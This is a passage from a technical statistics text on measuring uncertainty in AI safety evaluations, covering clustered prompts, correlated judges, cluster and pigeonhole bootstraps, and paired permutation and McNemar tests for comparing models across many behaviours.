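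Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be. In simulations, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true average only 60% to 72% of the time. If answers to safety prompts had a correlation of 0.75, the family-wise error rate in the eight-prompt example would be about 95%. The correlation for safety prompts may be lower. Zhou and colleagues used a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, and many of their problems were very easy or very hard for a given model.

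Repeating each problem helps little when runs are this similar. For the median model, an unlimited number of runs per problem would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% compared with a single run. An evaluator who can run only 40 trials should usually run one on each of 40 prompts.

This advice assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise to new prompts. If only the chosen prompts matter, differences between them are not sampling error, and repeated runs are the right way to improve precision. In that case, the intervals that treated all 495 runs as independent were about twice as wide as necessary. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the tolerance applies to a fixed list of prompts or to the kind of conduct they represent.

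Reports don't always give readers enough information to make the adjustment themselves. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers can't use the card to calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience.

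Clusters also arise without repeated sampling. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three public benchmarks whose questions come in groups. The clustered error was 1.1 times the ordinary error on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. The design effect is the square of this ratio, so it is about 9.3 for DROP.

### Which groups count as clusters

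Groups of problems with similar scores don't always add variation between evaluations. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, grouped the MATH-500 benchmark's problems by subject and difficulty. The design effect predicted the extra variation fairly well when each simulated evaluation included a random selection of these groups. When every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the extra variation disappeared and ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 99% of the time.

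Evaluators should cluster by whatever would change if they repeated the evaluation. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) treated the 14 subjects of the MMLU-Pro benchmark as clusters. Of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, the number that the benchmark could not reliably separate rose from four to six. This adjustment is appropriate if the subjects represent a wider range of possible subjects, but too strict if every version of the benchmark would contain the same 14.

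The same question applies to the Gemini audit, whose prompts belong to seven categories. Scores were much higher for demands for praise than for unethical requests. Part of the correlation of 0.171 probably comes from such differences between categories, which would not add sampling error if each repetition had the same number of prompts per category.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

An evaluator might try to reduce grading errors by using several judge models. The Kish formula, which is the effective sample size applied to judges, gives the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

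k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items from a language-inference benchmark, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer for each item was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

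The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made independent errors, allowing for the difficulty of each item, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes, including methods with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. Kohli found about two effective votes in a pairwise preference task as well, but didn't test how judges grade safety transcripts.

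An evaluator shouldn't count nine verdicts on one transcript as nine trials, and can avoid this by averaging them into one score. Resampling transcripts then accounts for judging errors that vary from one transcript to the next, but not for the judges' average error. In the Gemini audit, the main judge's scores were on average 0.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those of a judge from another company. The main judge's three votes on each response agreed closely, but all three could have been too high.

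### Resampling whole clusters

When trials are correlated, the standard solution is to resample whole clusters. If there are eight prompts with five answers each, the evaluator draws eight prompts with replacement and keeps all five answers to each, along with their scores on every behaviour. For prepivoting, the evaluator then resamples eight prompts from each first-level sample in the same way.

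The sycophancy column has 4 failures in 40 trials, spread over eight prompts. Resampling trials with the plain bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.21 against a 5% tolerance. Resampling prompts instead gives 0.26 if all four failures came from one prompt and 0.14 if they came from four different prompts. The value of 0.14 would be reasonable if failures really did avoid clustering, but with only eight prompts that pattern can easily arise by chance.

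The cluster bootstrap needs many clusters because it estimates the variation between clusters from those in the sample. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems generated from templates, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu varied the number of sources (templates or repositories) while keeping the total number of problems at 100 for GSM-Symbolic and 40 for SWE-bench. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals. The ordinary interval treats problems as independent.

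| Benchmark | Sources × problems | Ordinary interval | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |
| SWE-bench | 8 × 5 | – | 91% |
| SWE-bench | 4 × 10 | – | 82% |
| SWE-bench | 2 × 20 | – | 53% |
| SWE-bench | 1 × 40 | 83% | 0% |

With a single repository, every resample is identical and the interval has no width, as happens with a behaviour that never fails. The ten templates in GSM-Symbolic came from three difficulty levels, so each level had only three or four to resample. A plain bootstrap of G clusters estimates the variance of their average at (G − 1)/G of its true value, which is a quarter to a third too low here. Some of the shortfall on SWE-bench arose because the repositories contain different numbers of tasks, so choosing them with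 equal probability shifted the average score by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Qiu tested only one layer of resampling. A second layer that also resamples clusters should correct part of the shortfall, since it loses the same fraction of the variance again and so reveals the loss. It can't help with one cluster, and two or three clusters provide very little information for the correction.

Data from outside the evaluation can fill this gap. Qiu estimated ρ from separate pilot questions on GSM-Symbolic and from earlier submissions on SWE-bench, then widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals had 93% to 98% coverage on the designs with few sources, including the one with a single repository. The pilot for GSM-Symbolic needed at least 15 source questions to be reliable. An evaluator who tests successive models on the same behaviours could likewise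 estimate ρ from earlier results.

The method worked less well when the score for a problem was whether any of 16 attempts succeeded. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. A safety evaluator who records whether a model fails at least once in many attempts uses the same kind of score and would need to check the correction separately.

### One random weight for each cluster

A wild bootstrap can also preserve clusters. The evaluator draws one random weight per prompt and multiplies all of that prompt's centred scores by it.

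With eight prompts, random signs allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.4%. This is low enough for a common threshold but not for a Bonferroni correction for 60 behaviours.

Skewness is another difficulty. *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (Gafarov and Ura, 2026) cites a theorem that the usual wild cluster bootstrap doesn't achieve the higher-order accuracy of an Edgeworth correction when the clusters' contributions are skewed, and reports simulations consistent with it. *Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that, when the number of clusters is small and fixed, the known guarantees for this bootstrap require the clusters to be similar in rather restrictive ways.

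Those guarantees also rely on large clusters, and sampling more answers to each prompt may not help. A prompt that makes the model fail every time is still an outlier after a thousand answers, so failure rates across prompts stay skewed.

### When prompts are crossed with another factor

Sometimes every trial belongs to two clusters. An evaluator might test eight prompts under each of five system prompts, making 40 trials. Trials in the same row of this grid share a prompt, and those in the same column share a system prompt. If both were random draws from larger populations, the variance of the average is

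σ_A²/8 + σ_B²/5 + σ_E²/40

where σ_A² is the variance between prompts, σ_B² the variance between system prompts and σ_E² the remaining variance.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) reports McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap can estimate this variance exactly, even for a complete table with equal variances. The pigeonhole bootstrap approximates it well. It draws rows and columns separately, each with replacement, and keeps the scores where the selected rows and columns meet.

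The table shows the result for the 8 × 5 grid when prompts account for 20% of the variance of a single score, system prompts for 10% and other variation for 70%. The errors follow from the expected bootstrap variances.

| What the evaluator resamples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Individual trials | 39% too small |
| System prompts only | 31% too small |
| Prompts only | 23% too small |
| Prompts and system prompts | 13% too large |

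Resampling both factors counts some of the remaining noise more than once, so it tends to produce fewer false alarms than intended. Owen shows that this method is also mildly conservative for very large, uneven tables with many missing cells, provided the remaining noise doesn't dominate. For more than two factors, *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) studies a version of the method that gives each level of each factor a random weight and multiplies the weights that apply to a trial.

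The evaluator should resample only factors that represent a wider population. The Gemini audit compared the eight models and three kinds of instruction, so the prompts are the natural factor to resample.

### Dependence that follows the order of trials

Trials run close together in time can also depend on each other if an agent carries memory from one task to the next or a provider changes a model during the evaluation. The block bootstrap handles this by drawing runs of consecutive trials and joining them. Blocks need to be long enough to contain most of the dependence, but 40 trials divided into blocks of five give only eight blocks.

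The double block bootstrap draws blocks again from each first-level sample. Unlike a second layer of independent resampling, it can correct some of the error from dependence. Suppose each trial has a correlation of 0.2 with the next one and none with later ones. In a long series, the false-alarm rates at a nominal 5% level are as follows:

| Resampling at both layers | True false-alarm rate before adjustment | Second layer's estimate |
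|---|---|---|
| Individual trials | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Blocks of five | 5.5% | 5.4% |

In a block bootstrap, each join between blocks removes the dependence between two neighbouring trials. The second layer of resampling removes about the same fraction of the remaining dependence, so it gives a good estimate of the effect of this loss in the first layer. Independent resampling removes all the dependence in the first layer, so the second layer has none left to remove and can't estimate the effect.

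Block methods also require the evaluator to know the order of the trials. Zhou and colleagues sent their requests to model providers in batches, and the providers didn't reveal the processing order. An adaptive red-teaming campaign has a known order but still has to count as a single block.

### Modelling the clusters

A hierarchical model describes the variation between clusters directly. Bowyer and colleagues compared intervals from a Bayesian hierarchical model with other intervals on simulated pass/fail questions. The questions came in groups with different success rates, and the strength of the clustering varied between datasets. Only the hierarchical model's intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals from clustered standard errors and the bootstrap had the wrong coverage when samples were small. The hierarchical model had an advantage, however, because its assumptions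 exactly matched the process that generated the data.

For the 60-behaviour evaluation, a hierarchical model could be used to estimate one value of ρ from all 480 prompts, then simulate new sets of 40 trials with the failure rate set to the tolerance. The beta-binomial calculation produced its threshold of 11 failures this way. Like any simulation at the tolerance, this method also works for a behaviour with no observed failures.

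The statistical model must accurately describe how failure rates vary between prompts, including the rare prompts that matter most. Suppose that about 1% of prompts always make the AI model fail and the rest do so 4% of the time. The average failure rate is still 5% and ρ is still 0.2, but the threshold of 11 failures now gives a family-wise error rate of 13% instead of 4.7%. Even a set of 480 prompts would contain, on average, only about five that always cause failure.

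### What is proved for prepivoting with clusters

If clusters are independent, similar in distribution and equal in size, the evaluator can average each cluster's scores and treat the averages as the data. The prepivoting theorems for independent observations then apply to those averages, with the number of clusters, G, in place of n. Second-order accuracy then means an error of order 1/G, however many trials each cluster contains. This simple reduction doesn't apply when clusters have very different sizes.

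Treating prompts rather than trials as the independent units makes the theoretical guarantees even weaker for small evaluations. For 60 behaviours, Koike's theorem for the double wild bootstrap requires at least 69 prompts. With eight prompts, the error bound is about 61, ignoring constants, compared with 43 for 40 independent trials. Averaging the five pass/fail scores for each prompt doesn't remove the problem of discreteness either, because the average can take only six values.

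For a single statistic, a formula can correct the threshold without resampling. Gafarov and Ura derive an Edgeworth-based threshold for two-sided tests with clusters of different sizes. Its error shrinks faster than 1/G, where G is the number of clusters, and in their simulations it was more accurate than the normal threshold with as few as 10 clusters. But the theory requires continuous scores, and an evaluator who flags only high failure rates needs a one-sided version.

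For crossed factors, *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid in large samples. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (2017) shows that, for a single average, a studentised bootstrap can be more accurate than the normal approximation. *Inference for high-dimensional exchangeable arrays* (2020) gives error bounds for a bootstrap with random weights when there are many more statistics than observations. None of these papers shows that a second layer of resampling improves the threshold for many behaviours at once.

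## Comparing two models on the same behaviours

An evaluator may have no fixed tolerance and only want to know whether a new model behaves worse than the one it replaces. The older model's results then take the place of the threshold, and a false alarm means flagging a behaviour on which the new model is no worse.

Those results are themselves noisy. Suppose an evaluator runs an old and a new model on the same 40 prompts for each of 60 independent behaviours, and both models have a true failure rate of 5% on every behaviour. If their failures are unrelated, keeping the family-wise error rate below 5% requires flagging a behaviour only when the new model fails at least 7 more times than the old one, which gives an error rate of 3.9%. A new model that fails 20% of the time on one behaviour would then be missed about 57% of the time, compared with 44% if it were tested against a fixed tolerance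 of 5%. The noise is smaller when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, because shared failures cancel in the difference.

### Swapping scores within prompts

A permutation test finds the margin without a formula for the distribution of the scores. For a judge that scores every transcript on all the behaviours, the paired version works like this:

1. For each prompt and behaviour, subtract the old model's score from the new model's. Average the differences for each behaviour and record the largest average.
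2. Toss a coin for each prompt. If it lands heads, swap the two models' scores on that prompt for all behaviours together, which reverses the sign of every difference.
3. Recompute the averages and record the largest.
4. Repeat for all 2ⁿ patterns of swaps, or for several thousand random ones.
5. Flag a behaviour if at most a share α of the recorded maxima, counting the original, are at least as large as its average difference.

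Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, traces the method to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who applied it in 1935 to Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants, working through 32,768 patterns without a computer.

The test is exact if the two models' outputs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them on any set of prompts does not change the probability of the data. With n prompts, all 2ⁿ swapped versions of the data are then equally likely, so the real one has at most a 5% chance of being among the most extreme 5%. This holds for any number of prompts and any correlation between behaviours, including when scores are pass/fail. A behaviour on which the models really differ can only raise the common threshold for the others, which reduces power, and step-down testing can recover part of that power.

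The wild bootstrap with random signs is almost the same calculation, but it subtracts each behaviour's average first and so loses the exactness.

An evaluator who draws patterns at random must count the original data as one of them. Phipson and Smyth (2010) found that genomics researchers often leave it out, which makes their published p-values too small by about one divided by the number of patterns. This error matters most at the strict significance levels that multiple testing requires.

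If each model answers every prompt five times, the evaluator swaps all five answers together as one cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) flips signs by cluster in this way. The choice of unit can change whether a difference is significant. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares methods for picking varied answers from a pool of model outputs. In one comparison, the difference was significant when the test paired results by pool, with the questions fixed, but not when it paired them by question. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new prompts needs to pair results by question.

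### How few discordant prompts limit the p-value

With pass/fail scores, swapping the two models' scores affects the result only on discordant prompts, which one model passes and the other fails. Suppose that, out of 40 prompts for sycophancy, both models pass 34, both fail 1, and only the new model fails the other 5. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap or keep the scores on those 5 prompts, and only the original arrangement gives a difference as large as 5. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/32, or about 0.031, which is the smallest possible with five discordant prompts.

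| Only the new model fails | Only the old model fails | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 prompts | 0 | 0.063 |
| 5 prompts | 0 | 0.031 |
| 10 prompts | 0 | 0.00098 |
| 11 prompts | 0 | 0.00049 |
| 13 prompts | 1 | 0.00092 |
| 14 prompts | 1 | 0.00049 |

A Bonferroni correction for 60 behaviours requires a p-value of at most 0.00083. To meet this threshold, the new model must fail at least 11 prompts that the old one passes if the reverse never happens, or at least 14 if it happens once. If the true failure rates are 20% for the new model and 5% for the old one, the new model fails only 7.6 such prompts on average.

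*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives the smallest p-value a two-sided test can produce as 2/2ᶠ, where F is the number of units to swap. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a typical small case, in which changing the prompt raised the number of flawed designs that Claude Fable 5.1 rejected from 15 of 20 to 18 of 20, with four changes in one direction and one in the other. The p-value was 0.38, or 1 after Holm's correction for 40 tests. With only five changes, it could not have been below 0.0625, so this comparison could not have reached significance at the 5% level even without the correction.

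Permuting the largest difference can give a much smaller p-value than Bonferroni. Suppose again that sycophancy has 5 discordant prompts, all failed only by the new model, and that none of the other 59 behaviours has more than 4. No swap can then give another behaviour a difference of 5, so the p-value is still 1/32 after allowing for all 60 behaviours. Bonferroni would multiply it by 60. Usually a few of the 60 behaviours have more than 4 discordant prompts, which is why the margin in the opening example was 7. *Multiple McNemar Tests* (Westfall, Troendle and Pennello, 2010) also uses the exact distributions of all the test statistics, and its method controls the family-wise error rate under minimal assumptions.

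For a single pass/fail behaviour, the swap test is the same as McNemar's exact test, which *evalci* uses when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs. "Exact" here means only that the error rate stays within its limit. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found false-alarm rates barely above 3% at a nominal 5%, even with 100 pairs. A "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, came closer to 5%. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) treats the exact test's conservatism as useful in very small samples because it guards against announcing improvements that are only noise.

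### Equal averages with different distributions

Two models can have the same average score without being exchangeable. For one pass/fail behaviour with one answer per prompt, equal failure rates are enough to make the test exact. When the models disagree on a prompt, either one is equally likely to be the one that failed, so the differences are symmetric. For graded scores, equal averages don't guarantee symmetric differences, so the test may not be exact.

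Suppose a judge grades severity from 0 to 10. The new model always scores 1, while the old model scores 0 on 90% of prompts and 10 on the rest, so both average 1. With 40 prompts, the swap test at the 5% level wrongly flags the new model as worse whenever the old one has at most one severe failure, which happens 8% of the time. With 30 prompts, the same rule gives a false-alarm rate of 18%. A small sample often misses the old model's rare severe scores, which makes the new model look consistently worse.

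This error disappears as the number of prompts grows. Swapping leaves the square of each difference unchanged, and when the true average difference is zero, those squares determine the variance of the observed average. As *Randomization Inference* explains, the paired test is therefore valid in large samples even without symmetry.

The error can be permanent when the models run on different prompts. The evaluator then shuffles all the trials between the two models instead of swapping within prompts. The variance of the true difference in averages is

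σ_new²/n_new + σ_old²/n_old

but the variance after shuffling is approximately

σ_new²/n_old + σ_old²/n_new

The permutation test's variance formula divides each model's variance by the other model's sample size. Suppose the evaluator compares 40 new trials with 400 archived ones, and the standard deviations are 2 points for the new model and 0.5 for the old. A nominal 5% test then raises false alarms 25% of the time, and adding trials in the same proportion doesn't help. This formula matches the correct one if the variances or the sample sizes are equal. Otherwise, dividing the difference by a standard error that estimates each group's variance separately restores the correct rate in large samples and keeps the test exact for identical distributions, as *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) showed.

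Exact equality may also be too strict a standard. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (*Testing for LLM response differences*, 2025) found that a trivial rewording of a question about Ronald Fisher raised a small Llama model's rate of answering "Yes" from 87.0% to 94.8%. With enough samples, any test of equality will detect such differences. An evaluator can allow a margin and count a behaviour as worse only if its failure rate has risen by more than, say, 2 percentage points. But pass/fail differences of −1, 0 and 1 aren't symmetric around 0.02, so the swap test is no longer exact.

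### Prepivoting before permuting

Dividing by a standard error doesn't repair the largest of several differences, because shuffling can also change the correlations between behaviours. Fogarty (2021), in *Prepivoted Permutation Tests*, offers a more general solution for independent samples:

1. Compute the statistic and estimate the distribution it would have if the averages were equal but the distributions could differ.
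2. Put the statistic through this estimated distribution function. The result is one minus an ordinary large-sample p-value.
3. Shuffle the trials between the models and repeat both steps, estimating the distribution afresh each time.
4. Flag a difference if the original value exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the shuffled values.

If the two models' scores have the same distribution, the test is exact because shuffling is valid for any statistic. If only the averages are equal, the distributions of the original and shuffled values both approach uniform between 0 and 1 as the samples grow, so the threshold approaches the correct one.

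Gaussian prepivoting uses a normal distribution with estimated variances and correlations. For a single difference in averages, this is equivalent to permuting the t statistic. The distribution of the largest of several differences has no simple formula, so Fogarty approximated it with 1,000 random normal vectors for every shuffle. Bootstrap prepivoting instead resamples each model's trials separately within every shuffle. With 999 shuffles and 500 resamples per shuffle, this means computing about half a million statistics.

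The bootstrap improves the order of the error only when the statistic is already a pivot in large samples. Fogarty simulated this with exponential scores, skewed in opposite directions for the two groups so that the skewness adds up in the difference. One group had 30% of the trials. The table gives the false-alarm rates at a nominal 5% level when the two groups' averages were equal.

| Statistic permuted | Order of error | 50 trials in total | 100 | 250 | 5,000 |
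|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | does not vanish | 12.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 9.2% |
| t statistic (Gaussian prepivoting) | n^(−1/2) | 11.9% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| Raw difference, bootstrap prepivoting | n^(−1/2) | 13.0% | 9.8% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| t statistic, Edgeworth correction | n^(−1) | 8.7% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| t statistic, bootstrap prepivoting | n^(−1) | 7.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
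| t statistic, both | n^(−3/2) | 6.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

When the raw statistic isn't a pivot, the evaluator can apply Gaussian prepivoting first and bootstrap the result, which gives the n^(−1) order.

Another of Fogarty's simulations is closer to a safety evaluation because it used the largest absolute t statistic over 15 outcomes. One group's scores were log-normal and independent, while the other's were normal with correlations of 0.8. With 45 trials in one group and 105 in the other, the false-alarm rate was 33% without prepivoting, 31% with the Gaussian version and 10.5% with the bootstrap. The bootstrap removed most of the error, but its false-alarm rate at this realistic size was still about twice the intended 5%. At 5,000 trials in total, the rates were 8.2%, 7.7% and 5.3%. The theory also assumes a fixed number of outcomes as trials increase, and its higher-order results for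 a difference in averages require continuous scores from at least one model.

Gaussian prepivoting has little to correct in a paired comparison. Swapping a whole prompt also leaves the product of any two behaviours' differences unchanged, so the variances and correlations are already right in large samples. The bootstrap version might reduce the error from skewness, as in the severity example, but Fogarty's results don't cover paired data. *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* (2016) cites theory and simulations in favour of permuting a studentised statistic within pairs, without a bootstrap.

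If the evaluator instead assigns each prompt to one of the models at random, *Gaussian Prepivoting for Finite Population Causal Inference* (Cohen and Fogarty, 2020) provides a method for comparing them. The method is exact when every prompt would receive the same score from either model, and valid in large samples when only the models' average scores over all the prompts are equal.

### An Edgeworth formula in place of the bootstrap

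Ghosh, Ayyala and Hellebuyck (2020), in *Two-Sample High Dimensional Mean Test Based On Prepivots*, avoid both shuffling and resampling. For each variable, they compute R, the absolute difference in averages divided by its standard error. Prepivoting would put R through its bootstrap distribution function, which they replace with

2Φ(R) − 1 + 2q̂(R)φ(R)/N

where N is the total number of trials and q̂ is a polynomial that corrects for the observed skewness and kurtosis. They convert each result to a standard normal value and take the largest, M. With d variables, the test rejects equality when

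M² − 2 log d + log log d

exceeds a threshold from the extreme-value distribution, which describes the maximum of many normal variables. At the 5% level this threshold is 3.41. For 60 behaviours it means flagging when M exceeds 3.19, slightly above the 3.14 that would be right for independent normal statistics, so the family-wise error rate would be about 4.1%.

In simulations with 35 trials per group and 200, 1,000 or 3,000 variables, the false-alarm rate was between 3.1% and 5.1%, while a rival test based on the maximum reached 14%. The 3.1% to 5.1% range is unusually good for so few trials, but both groups had the same distribution in every simulation of the error rate, and a permutation test would have been exact in that case. Because the groups were also the same size, the skewness of the two averages cancelled in their difference. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how the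 test performs on models with equal averages and different score distributions.

The proof assumes bounded eighth moments and Cramér's condition, which pass/fail scores violate. It also limits the sum of squared correlations between any one variable's statistic and all the others, which rules out a common factor when d is large. Simulated error rates still stayed close to 5% when every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.4. The argument also treats the transformed statistics as jointly normal because each is normal on its own, which doesn't follow in general. An evaluator who flags only increases in failure would need a one-sided version of the formula, with a skewness term of order n^(−1/2).

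### Comparing more than two models

Each additional model increases the number of comparisons. Four models form six pairs, so 60 behaviours give 360 tests, and the Bonferroni correction then requires at least 13 discordant prompts, all in the same direction.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models. A single analysis of variance, which tests whether any of the models differ, had a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, compared with 4.2% for Bonferroni-corrected pairwise tests and 19.2% for uncorrected ones. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three was borderline, because its p-value under another reasonable statistical model was 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033.

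A permutation version of the overall test shuffles all the models' labels within each prompt. This shuffle isn't valid for testing a particular pair, because a third model with very different scores would distort the shuffled data. A test for a pair should swap only those two models' scores. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the speed and efficiency of the code they write, shuffles labels only for the overall test. For its 78 pairs of models, it resamples whole problems with a bootstrap and applies Holm's correction.
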